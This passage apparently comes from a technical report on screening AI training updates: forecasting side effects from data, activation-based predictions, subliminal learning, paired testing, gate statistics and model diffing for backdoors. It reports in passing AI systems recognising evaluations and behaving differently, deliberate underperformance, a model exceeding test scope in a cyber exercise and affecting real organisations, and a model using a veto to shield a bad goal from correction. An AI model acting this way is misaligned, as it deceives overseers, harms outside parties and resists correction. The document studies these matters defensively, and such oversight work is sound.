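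To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and checked for 16 behaviors, which gave more than 5,000 questions. Each dataset had 1,000 examples. Ten datasets had a fault subtle enough to get past an automatic safety check, such as finance answers that gave confident forecasts without mentioning uncertainty. Six contained plain questions and answers on subjects like astronomy. The other 16 came from two public collections of ordinary training conversations, and in ten of those datasets, 10% to 50% of the examples were faulty.

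The test for each behavior was a set of 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad answer each. Every model answered each question 20 times before training and 20 times after it. A behavior counted as having risen only if the increase in bad answers was statistically significant and also exceeded a threshold:

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change that the same model showed after training on the six plain datasets. Chen and colleagues chose K separately for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless training runs would exceed the threshold. Any training shifts a model's answers a little, so a review board could also measure the shift from harmless updates and use it to judge whether the shift from a new update is unusual.

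### Four signals and one equation

The program works from four numbers, all available before the model trains on the proposed data:

- The base rate, α, is how often the behavior rose in earlier training runs on other data.
- Coherence, γ, is how consistently the data pushes towards this behavior. An AI agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any corrupting patterns. Another model reads the report and some of the examples, then gives a score from 0 to 100.
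- Breadth, B, is the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any of the 16 behaviors. Chen and colleagues include it because data that pushes hard towards one kind of misbehavior often brings out several others.
- Susceptibility, b, is how often the model chooses the bad answers before training.

Logistic regression, a standard way of turning several measurements into a probability, combines the four. With each number expressed in standard deviations above or below its average, the probability p is

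p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

If all four are average, p is about 12%. It rises to 48% if coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the base rate is too. Coherence and breadth almost always rise together, and B already accounts for most of their shared effect, which explains the unexpected minus sign in front of γ. Leaving γ out barely changes the forecasts.

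Chen and colleagues tested the program on 426 questions about the five most capable models, using datasets it had not learned from. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a random case in which the behavior rose than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four-signal program scored 0.801, while leading AI models that read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

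The equation contributed less than the numbers that went into it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when it was given the same four numbers and was free to combine them in any way. But its probabilities were much less accurate than the program's, and a reviewer needs to know whether events given a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. The program's forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for leading models asked directly.

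Much of the 0.801 comes from knowing which behaviors tend to rise after any training. A version that used only the base rate and susceptibility, without looking at the data, scored 0.736. That knowledge is little help to a reviewer choosing between two datasets, since a behavior's base rate is the same for both. Within a single behavior, the version that didn't look at the data scored 0.70, and versions that did scored about 0.80. This difference is the best estimate of what the automatic reading adds.

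The program is also little help in predicting how different models will respond to the same data, because only susceptibility depends on the model, and susceptibility has a small weight. Chen and colleagues describe the program as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. They tested it only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, so its accuracy on reinforcement learning like Composer's is unknown.

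### Why the same model can score 86% and also do no better than chance

In the study by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time and human researchers were right 63% of the time. When Chen and colleagues asked the same model directly whether a behavior would rise, it was right 48.8% of the time on questions split evenly between yes and no. The tasks are different, so both results can be correct.

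Every dataset in the study by Ye and colleagues caused at least one of the eight listed behaviors, and naming any behavior it caused counted as correct. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the model had to predict whether one named behavior would rise, from data that might have no effect. It also had to predict whether the change would exceed the model's normal drift, without being told how large that drift was. Someone can be good at picking the most likely of eight outcomes and still be poor at judging whether a particular one will happen.

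Approving an update is closer to the harder task, so a company should not quote 86% as the accuracy of its AI screening. The easier task is still useful because a reviewer can ask a model which behaviors the data is most likely to encourage, then test those most thoroughly.

### Flagging examples and deleting them

A forecast covers a whole dataset, but a reviewer also needs to know which examples to worry about. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 that flattered the user and 250 in which a coding assistant deliberately underperformed. An AI classifier that read the examples without the forecast caught 2% of the underperformance examples. It caught 21%, its best result, when it was also given the forecast and the reasoning behind it. Some of the difference came from the wording of the prompt, since a more neutral prompt raised the rate without the forecast to 9%.

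They then applied the method to 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and it removed 244 of them. The table shows the resulting increase in bad multiple-choice answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 behaviors.

| Model trained | Nothing removed | 244 flagged examples removed | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
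| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged examples helped all three models, but for GPT-4.1 it helped less than removing the same number at random, and Chen and colleagues have not tested an explanation for this. Most of the improvements are also very small.

The benefit was harder to see in open conversation. An AI auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and an AI judge rated how concerning its behavior was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference well within the noise. Ordinary UltraChat conversations may contain too little harm for filtering to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with flattering examples, filtering cut the increase in bad multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

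These results support using the flags to decide which examples people read, but they are too weak to justify deleting everything a classifier flags. Flagged examples belong in the reviewer's separate sample of outliers.

### Looking at the model's internal activity

A team that has access to the model's weights can also measure how the model reacts internally to the data. The method in *From Data to Behavior* runs the untrained model over the training examples, records its internal activity at the end of each one, and averages the results:

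h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The researchers then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activity a at each layer:

a′ = a + c h

The number c sets the strength of the addition. If the data contains a hidden preference for pandas, the model's answers should now favour pandas too, even without training. The table compares these predictions with what happened when the researchers trained the model Qwen3-14B on four datasets, all filtered to remove visible traces of the preference.

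| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan has the right direction but is far too low, since the trained model names Reagan almost every time. The one for New York is wrong. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden lean. Keyword searches and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets, so even these rough predictions are an improvement.

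The method also takes less computing time than training. On Qwen3-14B, the panda prediction took about seven and a half minutes, while training took 42 minutes. On Gemma 3, the prediction took 12 minutes and training took about two hours.

The choice of c is a serious weakness. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one test with Reagan, using only four training examples, the predicted rate was 15.6% with c at 1, 17.6% at 2, and zero at 3, where the addition is strong enough to make the model produce nonsense. A reviewer can't choose c this way without knowing the right answer in advance. A team would have to set c using earlier updates whose effects it had already measured. It would also have to test the method on mixed data, because every example in these four datasets came from a set built to carry the bias.

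### Persona vectors and the trouble with labels

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a named trait. It is the difference between the model's average internal activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that show its opposite. A team can then rank training examples by how strongly the model's activity on each one points in that direction.

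Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether such directions predict side effects, on the hypothesis that training a model on one value also strengthens values with similar representations. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of four models on individual values and measured how each copy's adherence to the other values changed, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

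Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the measured changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Persona vectors and other methods based on internal activity did much better, with the best reaching 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 is strong enough to help choose which side effects to test for, but far too weak to justify approving an update without testing.

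The failure of the descriptions matters even to a reviewer who can't see the model's internals. An update described as "more empathetic" sounds safe, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The text-based method improved substantially when it compared examples of behavior instead of descriptions. A proposal should therefore include examples of what the model will learn to do, and a reviewer should give little weight to the trait's name.

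### Searching for signals that nobody can read

Subliminal learning is a harder test for any screening tool, because the trait has no visible connection to the data. Data attribution looks promising here since it ignores what an example means and estimates how training on it would affect a chosen behavior. A common formula is

influence = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here z is a training example, q is an answer that shows the behavior, and L is the model's error. ∇L gives the direction of weight change in which the error changes fastest. H describes how the error curves, and corrects for the error being more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. The influence is large when learning z and learning q would move the weights in similar directions.

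*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) reports that data attribution does not do so reliably. The experiments trained three student models on number sequences written by models with a favorite animal, testing three animals for each student. The best attribution method worked well for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the top-ranked 30% of sequences transmitted the whole preference, while training on small sets of the lowest-ranked sequences left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than it had before. The ranking was much less useful for elephants in the same model. When the method ranked whole sequences, it had no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations of student and animal, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the failures.

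Hiding individual numbers from training worked better than removing whole sequences, probably because the signal is in a few places scattered across many examples. This is awkward for human reviewers, who naturally accept or reject whole examples. The method also requires knowing what to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues ranked the data against answers that named the animal, using a model that already had the preference. A reviewer who knew that much could test for the preference directly.

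Egan and colleagues start without knowing the trait. The suspect model writes datasets on several unrelated subjects, and a team trains a separate copy of the same base model on each one. Skills vary with the subject, but a trait of the writer should leave a similar mark on every copy. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

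u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces what varies between datasets, leaving mainly what the copies share. Egan and colleagues calculated u from nine adapters and removed that direction from a tenth. This suppressed the animal preference and left performance on the task almost unchanged. When they pushed the weights several times further in that direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A person can recognize an odd habit like that without having suspected it beforehand.

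The evidence comes from one model with 7 billion weights, and all the traits tested were animal preferences. The calculation produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure and leave the interpretation to people. Because the calculation requires several training runs, it is better suited to occasional checks of the model that writes the data than to checks of every update.

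### Who may do the screening

The most convenient screener is the model that wrote the data, since it is already running and can handle the subject. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In each of five rounds, coding models wrote programs and were then trained on a selection of them. In some runs the models selected from their own programs, for example by rating each one good or bad and keeping the top quarter. In other runs a fixed rule selected the programs, such as whether they compiled.

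Their main theorem is short. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. Accepted programs then have the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Σ p(c′) r(c′)

where the sum covers every program the model might write. Suppose the reviewer becomes equally willing to accept everything the model is likely to write, so that r(c) is always some constant k. The sum is then also k, and q(c) = p(c). The review has no effect on the training data, even if k is low and the reviewer rejects most programs.

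When a model shares its weights with its reviewer, each round of training changes both, so the model can drift into this state, though the theorem doesn't prove that it must. In their experiments, Song and colleagues found the clearest signs in the good-or-bad ratings, which rose while the programs got worse. A compiler can't drift like this because its rules stay the same even if the model gets worse.

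The results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion weights, show why independence isn't enough. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are tests of programming ability.

| Selection rule | Selected programs that passed an execution check, round 5 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any self-training | – | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| Keep everything | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Keep what compiles | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
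| Keep what the model rates highest | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Every method left the model far worse than it started. With the compilation check, most of the selected programs ran, but a program can run and still do the wrong thing. On HumanEval+, selecting by the models' own ratings gave the best final score for three of the four models tested. Song and colleagues call their fixed rules "human" gates, but the rules checked for compilation, repetition and length, and no person reviewed anything. The experiment is therefore evidence about fixed automatic checks and can't show how well human reviewers would have done.

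A separate AI reviewer can stand in for an outside standard if the two stay close. Let ε be the largest difference between their acceptance probabilities for any program, and let z be the smallest share of the model's output that the outside standard would accept on any task. If ε is smaller than z, Song and colleagues prove that the two selected datasets differ by at most

2ε / (z − ε)

on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. If ε is 0.05 and the outside standard accepts half of the output, the limit is 0.22. If the standard accepts only a tenth, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing. An AI reviewer that was accurate enough for a good model may therefore be unsafe for a bad one, even if the reviewer itself hasn't changed.

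The screener should be a frozen model from a different family, and people should regularly check a sample of its decisions, with a larger sample when the rejection rate rises. Adding some datasets with known side effects also helps test whether the screener still detects them.

### Letting a model endorse its own updates

*Consent-Based RL*, an online forum post, proposes that during reinforcement learning, the model should review what happened and approve it before being trained on it. In the post's example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed arrives sooner by cutting across the curb and running over pedestrians, and training then makes it more likely to do the same again.

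The judge would be a frozen copy of the model from before training began, so its standards could not drift. Copies from later checkpoints would judge the same actions, and a person would investigate any disagreement. This is a sensible way to direct human attention, because a disagreement shows which case to examine and roughly when the model's judgment changed.

One difficulty, which the post acknowledges, is that an early copy may see a robot hitting a box when a later copy has learned that there is a person inside. One commenter pointed out that the judge's approval in effect becomes part of the reward, so training would favor whatever looks good to the judge. A language model has many more ways to exploit this than a delivery robot does. Another commenter noted that a veto over its own training would help a model protect a bad goal from correction.

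The proposal also relies on models' ability to predict which traits an example would reinforce. When Chen and colleagues had models predict the effects of training on themselves, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Those models were weaker than the leading ones, so stronger models may do better. For now, reviewers have good reason to investigate when a model flags an update, but a model's approval is weak evidence that the update is safe.

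The commenters' point about rewards applies to every tool in this section. Chen and colleagues suggest that their forecaster could one day be used to train a model to write safer data. A team that did this would need a different forecaster when approving data, because the model would have learned to write data that scores well on the original.

### How to put a score in front of a reviewer

People tend to defer to machine advice, so reviewers should write down their own predictions before they see any scores. The screen can then show the predictions and scores side by side. The figures below are invented.

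| Behavior | Reviewer's prediction | Program's forecast | How often it rises after similar updates | Evidence to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 15% | 48% | 25% | 60 answers that begin by praising the question |
| Hiding uncertainty | 40% | 35% | 30% | 22 estimates given without a range |
| Resisting shutdown | 5% | 12% | 12% | None found |

The first row deserves the most time because the reviewer's prediction differs from the program's result. The reviewer can open the 60 answers and decide whether the praise is a real pattern. If it is, the team can rewrite those answers. If the program flagged ordinary politeness as flattery, the reviewer can keep the original prediction and record why. A single pass-or-fail result would not show the reviewer which answers to check.

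Each forecast should appear next to the usual rate because a percentage is easy to misread on its own. The 12% forecast for resisting shutdown, for example, is no higher than usual, so reviewers learn little from it about this particular dataset. Some behaviors may also rise even when every forecast is low. If each of 16 behaviors has a 12% chance of rising, about two of them will rise on average.

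The forecast also gives only the probability of an increase, not its size. When Chen and colleagues trained on data other than the plain questions and answers, 15% of the increases they recorded were smaller than one percentage point. A 70% chance of a tiny increase in flattery may matter less than a 10% chance that the model starts helping with malware, and the reviewer has to make that judgment.

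A high score may move an update into a stricter class of review, but a low score should never move it into a lighter one, because the program checks for a fixed list of behaviors and can miss a hidden signal completely. Once engineers have tested the update, the board can add the measured result to the same table. After a few dozen updates, the board will know which behaviors its reviewers predict better than the program and which ones they should leave to the program.

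## Train a trial copy and test it

Engineers can measure an update's effects by applying it to an isolated copy of the current checkpoint, then running the same tests on the updated copy and the current model. Reading the data or forecasting from it gives only an estimate. The training may be quick; SEAL's trial updates took less than a minute each. Testing usually takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

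The copy must be isolated. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) warns that AI systems can cause harm during evaluation, even to organizations that have no part in the test. One reason is that evaluators sometimes relax safeguards to see what they would otherwise suppress. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A trial copy should therefore have no internet connection, no working passwords and only simulated versions of its tools. Any learning during use should also be turned off, or the copy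 will learn from the tests.

### The paired test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question well once and badly the next time. Questions also differ in difficulty. A paired test reduces both sources of noise by giving the two models the same prompts and the same random seeds, the numbers used to generate the random choices.

Fan and colleagues used paired tests to measure whether a model's edits to its own weights had helped. On each problem i, they subtracted the original model's success rate from the edited model's to get a difference, dᵢ. For m problems, the estimated change δ and its standard error SE are

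δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

SE = √[ Σ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

A change of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. Because both models answer the same problems, the difficulty of each problem largely cancels out in dᵢ. This is how Fan and colleagues could establish that a gain of only 1.1 points on 490 problems was real. If each model had answered a different set of 490 problems, one set could easily have been a point or two harder than the other.

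Using the same seeds helps less than using the same prompts, because once the candidate generates one different word, the rest of its answer may differ too.

The formula counts each problem once, no matter how many times the models answer it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that, when testing agents that revise their own software, repeating a task reduces the noise in its result but does not add a task. A test with 4,000 answers may contain only 500 questions, so a reviewer should ask which number the error margin is based on.

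Fan and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A net gain of ten correct answers can consist of 50 gains and 40 losses. The 40 lost answers are among the most useful for a reviewer to read after a test, because they may have something in common.

### What to put in the test

The test should cover much more than the purpose of the update, because side effects appear elsewhere.

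| Part of the test | What engineers compare | A change it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Success on new questions of the kind the update is meant for | The 9-billion-weight model whose own edit left it unable to solve anything |
| Earlier skills | Results on the tests for previous updates | SEAL's gradual forgetting of earlier passages |
| Refusals | Harmful requests refused, and harmless ones refused by mistake | The coding model that went from 50 refusals to one |
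| Honesty | Whether the model admits that it is unsure, or that a task is impossible | The dishonesty linked to Opus 4.7's business training |
| Long agent tasks | Actions over many steps, including the response to planted instructions | The computer-operating agent that began clicking on phishing sites |
| Open-ended probing | Long conversations with an auditing model that looks for anything odd | The model that talked as if it lived in the nineteenth century |

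A large developer tests more than this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which also cover escapes from isolated environments, bias in the model's own favor and the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. A team that trains one adapter a week can't run all of these tests, but it can use the list to look for gaps in its own.

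Nothing shown to the auditing model or any AI judge should reveal which of the two models is the candidate. Reviewers should read the worst conversations as well as check the average score, since one alarming conversation in 1,500 barely changes the average. Both models also need the system prompt, memory and tools they would have in deployment, since a trait may appear under one system prompt but not another.

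### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the current model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and the board wants to know if an update has doubled that rate. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. The level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If p is the current rate and q the rate to detect, each model has to give about

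n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

independent answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, n is about 2,300. Other cases need very different numbers.

| Rise in bad answers | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Comparing the two models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the candidate repeats all of the current model's bad answers and adds new ones, about 780 prompts are enough to detect a rise in bad answers from 1% to 2%. There is no reduction if the two models' failures are unrelated.

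A test with too few answers tends to make an update look safe. A model that gives a bad answer 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 attempts, so a perfect score on 300 prompts can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. For rare and serious behavior, prompts that are likely to provoke it make a better test than thousands of ordinary questions.

### A hundred updates in a row

These calculations are for one behavior and one update. If a board tests 100 harmless updates at the 5% level, it will get five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is

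1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Testing many behaviors makes this worse. With 16 independent tests per update, 56% of harmless updates would set off at least one alarm.

The board could repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts, and block the update only if the second test also raises one. This cuts the false-alarm rate for each test from 5% to 0.25% or less, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real doubling from 80% to 64%, because both tests have to detect it. Alternatively, the board could use a stricter significance level from the start. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 tests near 5%, each test would have to run at the 0.05% level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power would then take about 5,500 answers from each model.

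Real declines that are too small to detect are a more serious problem. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and every update lowers that by 0.3 points. Detecting one such drop would take about 37,000 answers from each model, so the updates keep passing. After 100 updates, the model refuses 68%.

A rule that explicitly allows small losses has the same effect. Wei and colleagues show that if update u may make an old task worse by at most εᵤ, the only guarantee after k updates is

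total loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

With an allowance of half a point, 40 updates can take away 20 points without breaking the rule once.

As with automatic updates, the remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed original as well as with the current model. In the refusal example, a comparison with the original using 2,300 answers would probably reveal the decline by the fifth update, when it has reached 1.5 points. The board needs to keep the original model runnable, because every new set of prompts has to be run on it too.

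Comparing the trial copy only with the original model can miss the loss of skills learned in between. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A rule that allows a five-point loss from the original would accept the final model, even though its success rate is 64 points below the peak. Ma and Wu therefore keep a reference model for each skill. To keep the standard from falling, they replace the reference with a newer model only when the test shows, with high confidence, that the newer model is at least as good.

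### Judge the gate by the useful updates it blocks

A gate that rejects every update will never let a harmful one through, so Ma and Wu argue that a gate's record should also include the useful updates it blocked. They count a missed opportunity for each round in which at least one candidate met every requirement but the gate adopted none that did. Counting every good candidate the gate rejected would be misleading, because it can adopt only one even when four are good.

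One approach, for robots that learn one task after another, uses a gate to decide whether to accept a candidate model. The candidate must improve on the new task and must not lose more than a set amount of performance on the old ones. The gate accepts it if the evidence shows it meets every requirement, rejects it if the evidence shows it fails one, and otherwise defers the decision.

The choice of statistical method affects how many attempts the test needs. One common method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, calculates the margin of error from the range of possible results and ignores how much the results vary. Suppose there are three comparisons and the gate allows a five-point loss. Even if the candidate and the reference do equally well on every attempt, this method needs 4,229 pairs of attempts per comparison before it can accept the candidate. That is 25,374 attempts in all, more than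 the 20,000 that Ma and Wu allowed.

Their alternative counts the disagreements between the two models, and it needs only 117 pairs in the same situation. If the candidate failed where the reference succeeded more than 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no such case in 117 pairs would be at most

0.95¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.25%

That is strict enough to allow for the other comparisons and later updates. The number of pairs needed grows slowly, reaching 222 for the eighth update with ten comparisons.

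Ma and Wu tried several rules in a simple simulator where a program chooses how hard to push an object so that it moves the right distance. Ten tasks arrived one after another, and the tests for each update could use up to 2,000 attempts.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Always train on the new task alone | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
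| Always train on new and old examples together | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gate based on the range of results | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate based on paired disagreements | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Neither gate accepted a harmful update. The range-based gate was no better than never updating, and the paired gate missed most of its opportunities to improve the model. When both gates were tested on the same series of updates, the paired gate accepted 31.6% with 2,000 attempts and 89% with 20,000, while the range-based gate accepted none.

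Training on old and new examples together, without a gate, did best. This is a reason not to rely on a gate to make up for careless training, but it doesn't show that gates are unnecessary. The simulator was very simple, the programs knew which task they faced, and some candidates could not affect old skills. An update to a language model can go wrong in many more ways. Ma and Wu have not tested their method on a language model, and they expect larger shared models to produce more disagreements, which would require more evidence.

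Every few months, a review board could take a random sample of the updates it rejected or deferred and test them much more thoroughly than usual. If most turn out to have been good, the gate needs better tests or more answers. The board should also record "not enough evidence" separately from "harmful", since a team can respond to the first by collecting more evidence.

### Tests wear out

A test becomes less trustworthy each time someone uses its result to choose an update. Suppose a system trains 20 candidates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them on 500 questions. The best score will be about 54% by luck. If the system keeps that candidate and repeats the process with the same questions, it gradually selects for whatever scores well on those particular questions.

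Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the system learns from the scores. Wei and colleagues point out that correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't fully solve it either, because each new candidate depends on earlier results. They recommend fresh questions for each decision, or statistical methods designed for reuse. They also note that Self-Harness, a system for improving agents, reuses a supposedly held-out set of tests during its search.

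A practical arrangement uses two collections of tests. Developers and the self-training system can use the first without limit. The release board draws new questions from the second for each decision, then moves them to the first. Questions about refusals and honesty are harder to replace than math problems, so the board should estimate how many updates its supply will cover.

New questions don't help if the scoring is wrong. In another experiment, Ma and Wu ran a search that made 256 attempts to find a candidate that did well in a slightly inaccurate simulator. The chosen candidate's success rate in the simulator was 40.8 percentage points higher than its true rate, and 41.9 points higher when every attempt used fresh random draws. An AI judge that gives higher scores to long, confident answers is likely to cause the same problem, however many new questions it grades. As with forecasters,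 the release board needs a different judge from the one that guided training.

### Models that notice the test

Even a fresh and accurate test measures only how the model behaves when tested. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described "some preliminary research" in which AI systems detected evaluations and changed their behavior. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

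A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge rates whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

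Comparing the candidate with the current model gives some protection against misleading results, because both may be equally likely to recognize a test. But an update can change that likelihood. If the candidate mentions tests more often than the current model and also behaves better, the board can't tell whether the update improved its conduct or its ability to recognize a test. Engineers should therefore count such mentions in both models' reasoning, though a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Replaying requests from real use, with personal details removed, makes a test harder to recognize than invented scenarios do.

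Bad behavior in a test remains strong evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of failure, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation. A board should therefore give a failed safety test more weight than a passed one.

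### Comparing the models from the inside

All of these tests look for behavior that somebody thought to test. Researchers have developed another approach, called model diffing, which compares the internal activity of two models and looks for whatever has changed. In its simplest form, both models process the same text and a program calculates

difference = activity in the candidate − activity in the current model

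*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that this method might have exposed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its public release. The suggestion is hypothetical, but it shows why a method that needs no list of expected faults is appealing.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. An AI agent received information about how a model differed before and after fine-tuning, could interact with both versions a few times, and had to work out the aim of the training. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the test models and did significantly better than agents that could only talk to the models.

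The standard for success was low, since the agent needed only a grade of 2 out of 5, and a 1 meant it had found nothing correct. The traces were also clearest after narrow training. They were weaker after training on a more realistic single subject, and broad training, such as turning a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A self-edit about one subject is close to narrow training, but a month of mixed updates probably isn't. Reviewers already know the declared aim, so the comparison is most useful when it reveals something that aim doesn't explain.

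Some methods have detected changes in a model that a reader could hardly find in its training data. A crosscoder is a program that learns a shared list of features, or patterns of internal activity that a person may be able to interpret, for two models. Standard crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning because it changes so little in the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that concentrates on the features that differ between the models. The researchers tried it on ten models with deliberately trained changes, including false facts, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. It reliably found internal directions that caused the new behavior, and the researchers could use these directions to reduce that behavior. But the models had only 1 to 9 billion weights, and the method did no better than simpler ones that don't learn a list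 of features.

Comparing the models is also a natural way to look for hidden triggers, since a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that a program searching for triggers should work directly on the difference between the models, because that change is what it needs to find. But if the text people choose to process doesn't contain the trigger, the models' activity on it may still show little.

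It can also be hard to tell whether a new feature comes from the training or only from the text used in the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method that changes one thing at a time. Researchers start with a list of features from the original model, then update it using the original model with the new data, the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally the fine-tuned model with the new data. Only features that first appear in the last step are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

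For now, these comparisons are most useful for suggesting further tests. If a feature related to praise grows stronger after an update about tax law, engineers can test the candidate for flattery. If the comparison finds nothing, the board should still require the ordinary tests.

### Testing how a system develops

A trial copy shows the effect of one update, but an operator may want to know what the whole updating process will do over months. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is an early test of this kind. It gives a system an ordered series of related problems, such as questions about one database, and rewards it for using earlier experience on later ones. The environment can change partway through, so the system has to adapt again. The benchmark measures whether the system learns well, not whether it stays safe.

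Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose a broader version. They consider testing after every change ideal but infeasible when a general-purpose system changes often and differently for each user. They want evaluators to run many copies of the system in an isolated environment over long series of interactions. Some copies would interact with simulated ordinary users, some with attackers, and some would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test each copy and switch learning back on. The records would show which kinds of behavior the system can develop and how often. Evaluators could also use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a system in use will develop.

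One obstacle Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge is that learning systems may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If the gap between two copies doubled with each update, a difference of 0.01 points would grow to about 10 points after ten updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four updates.

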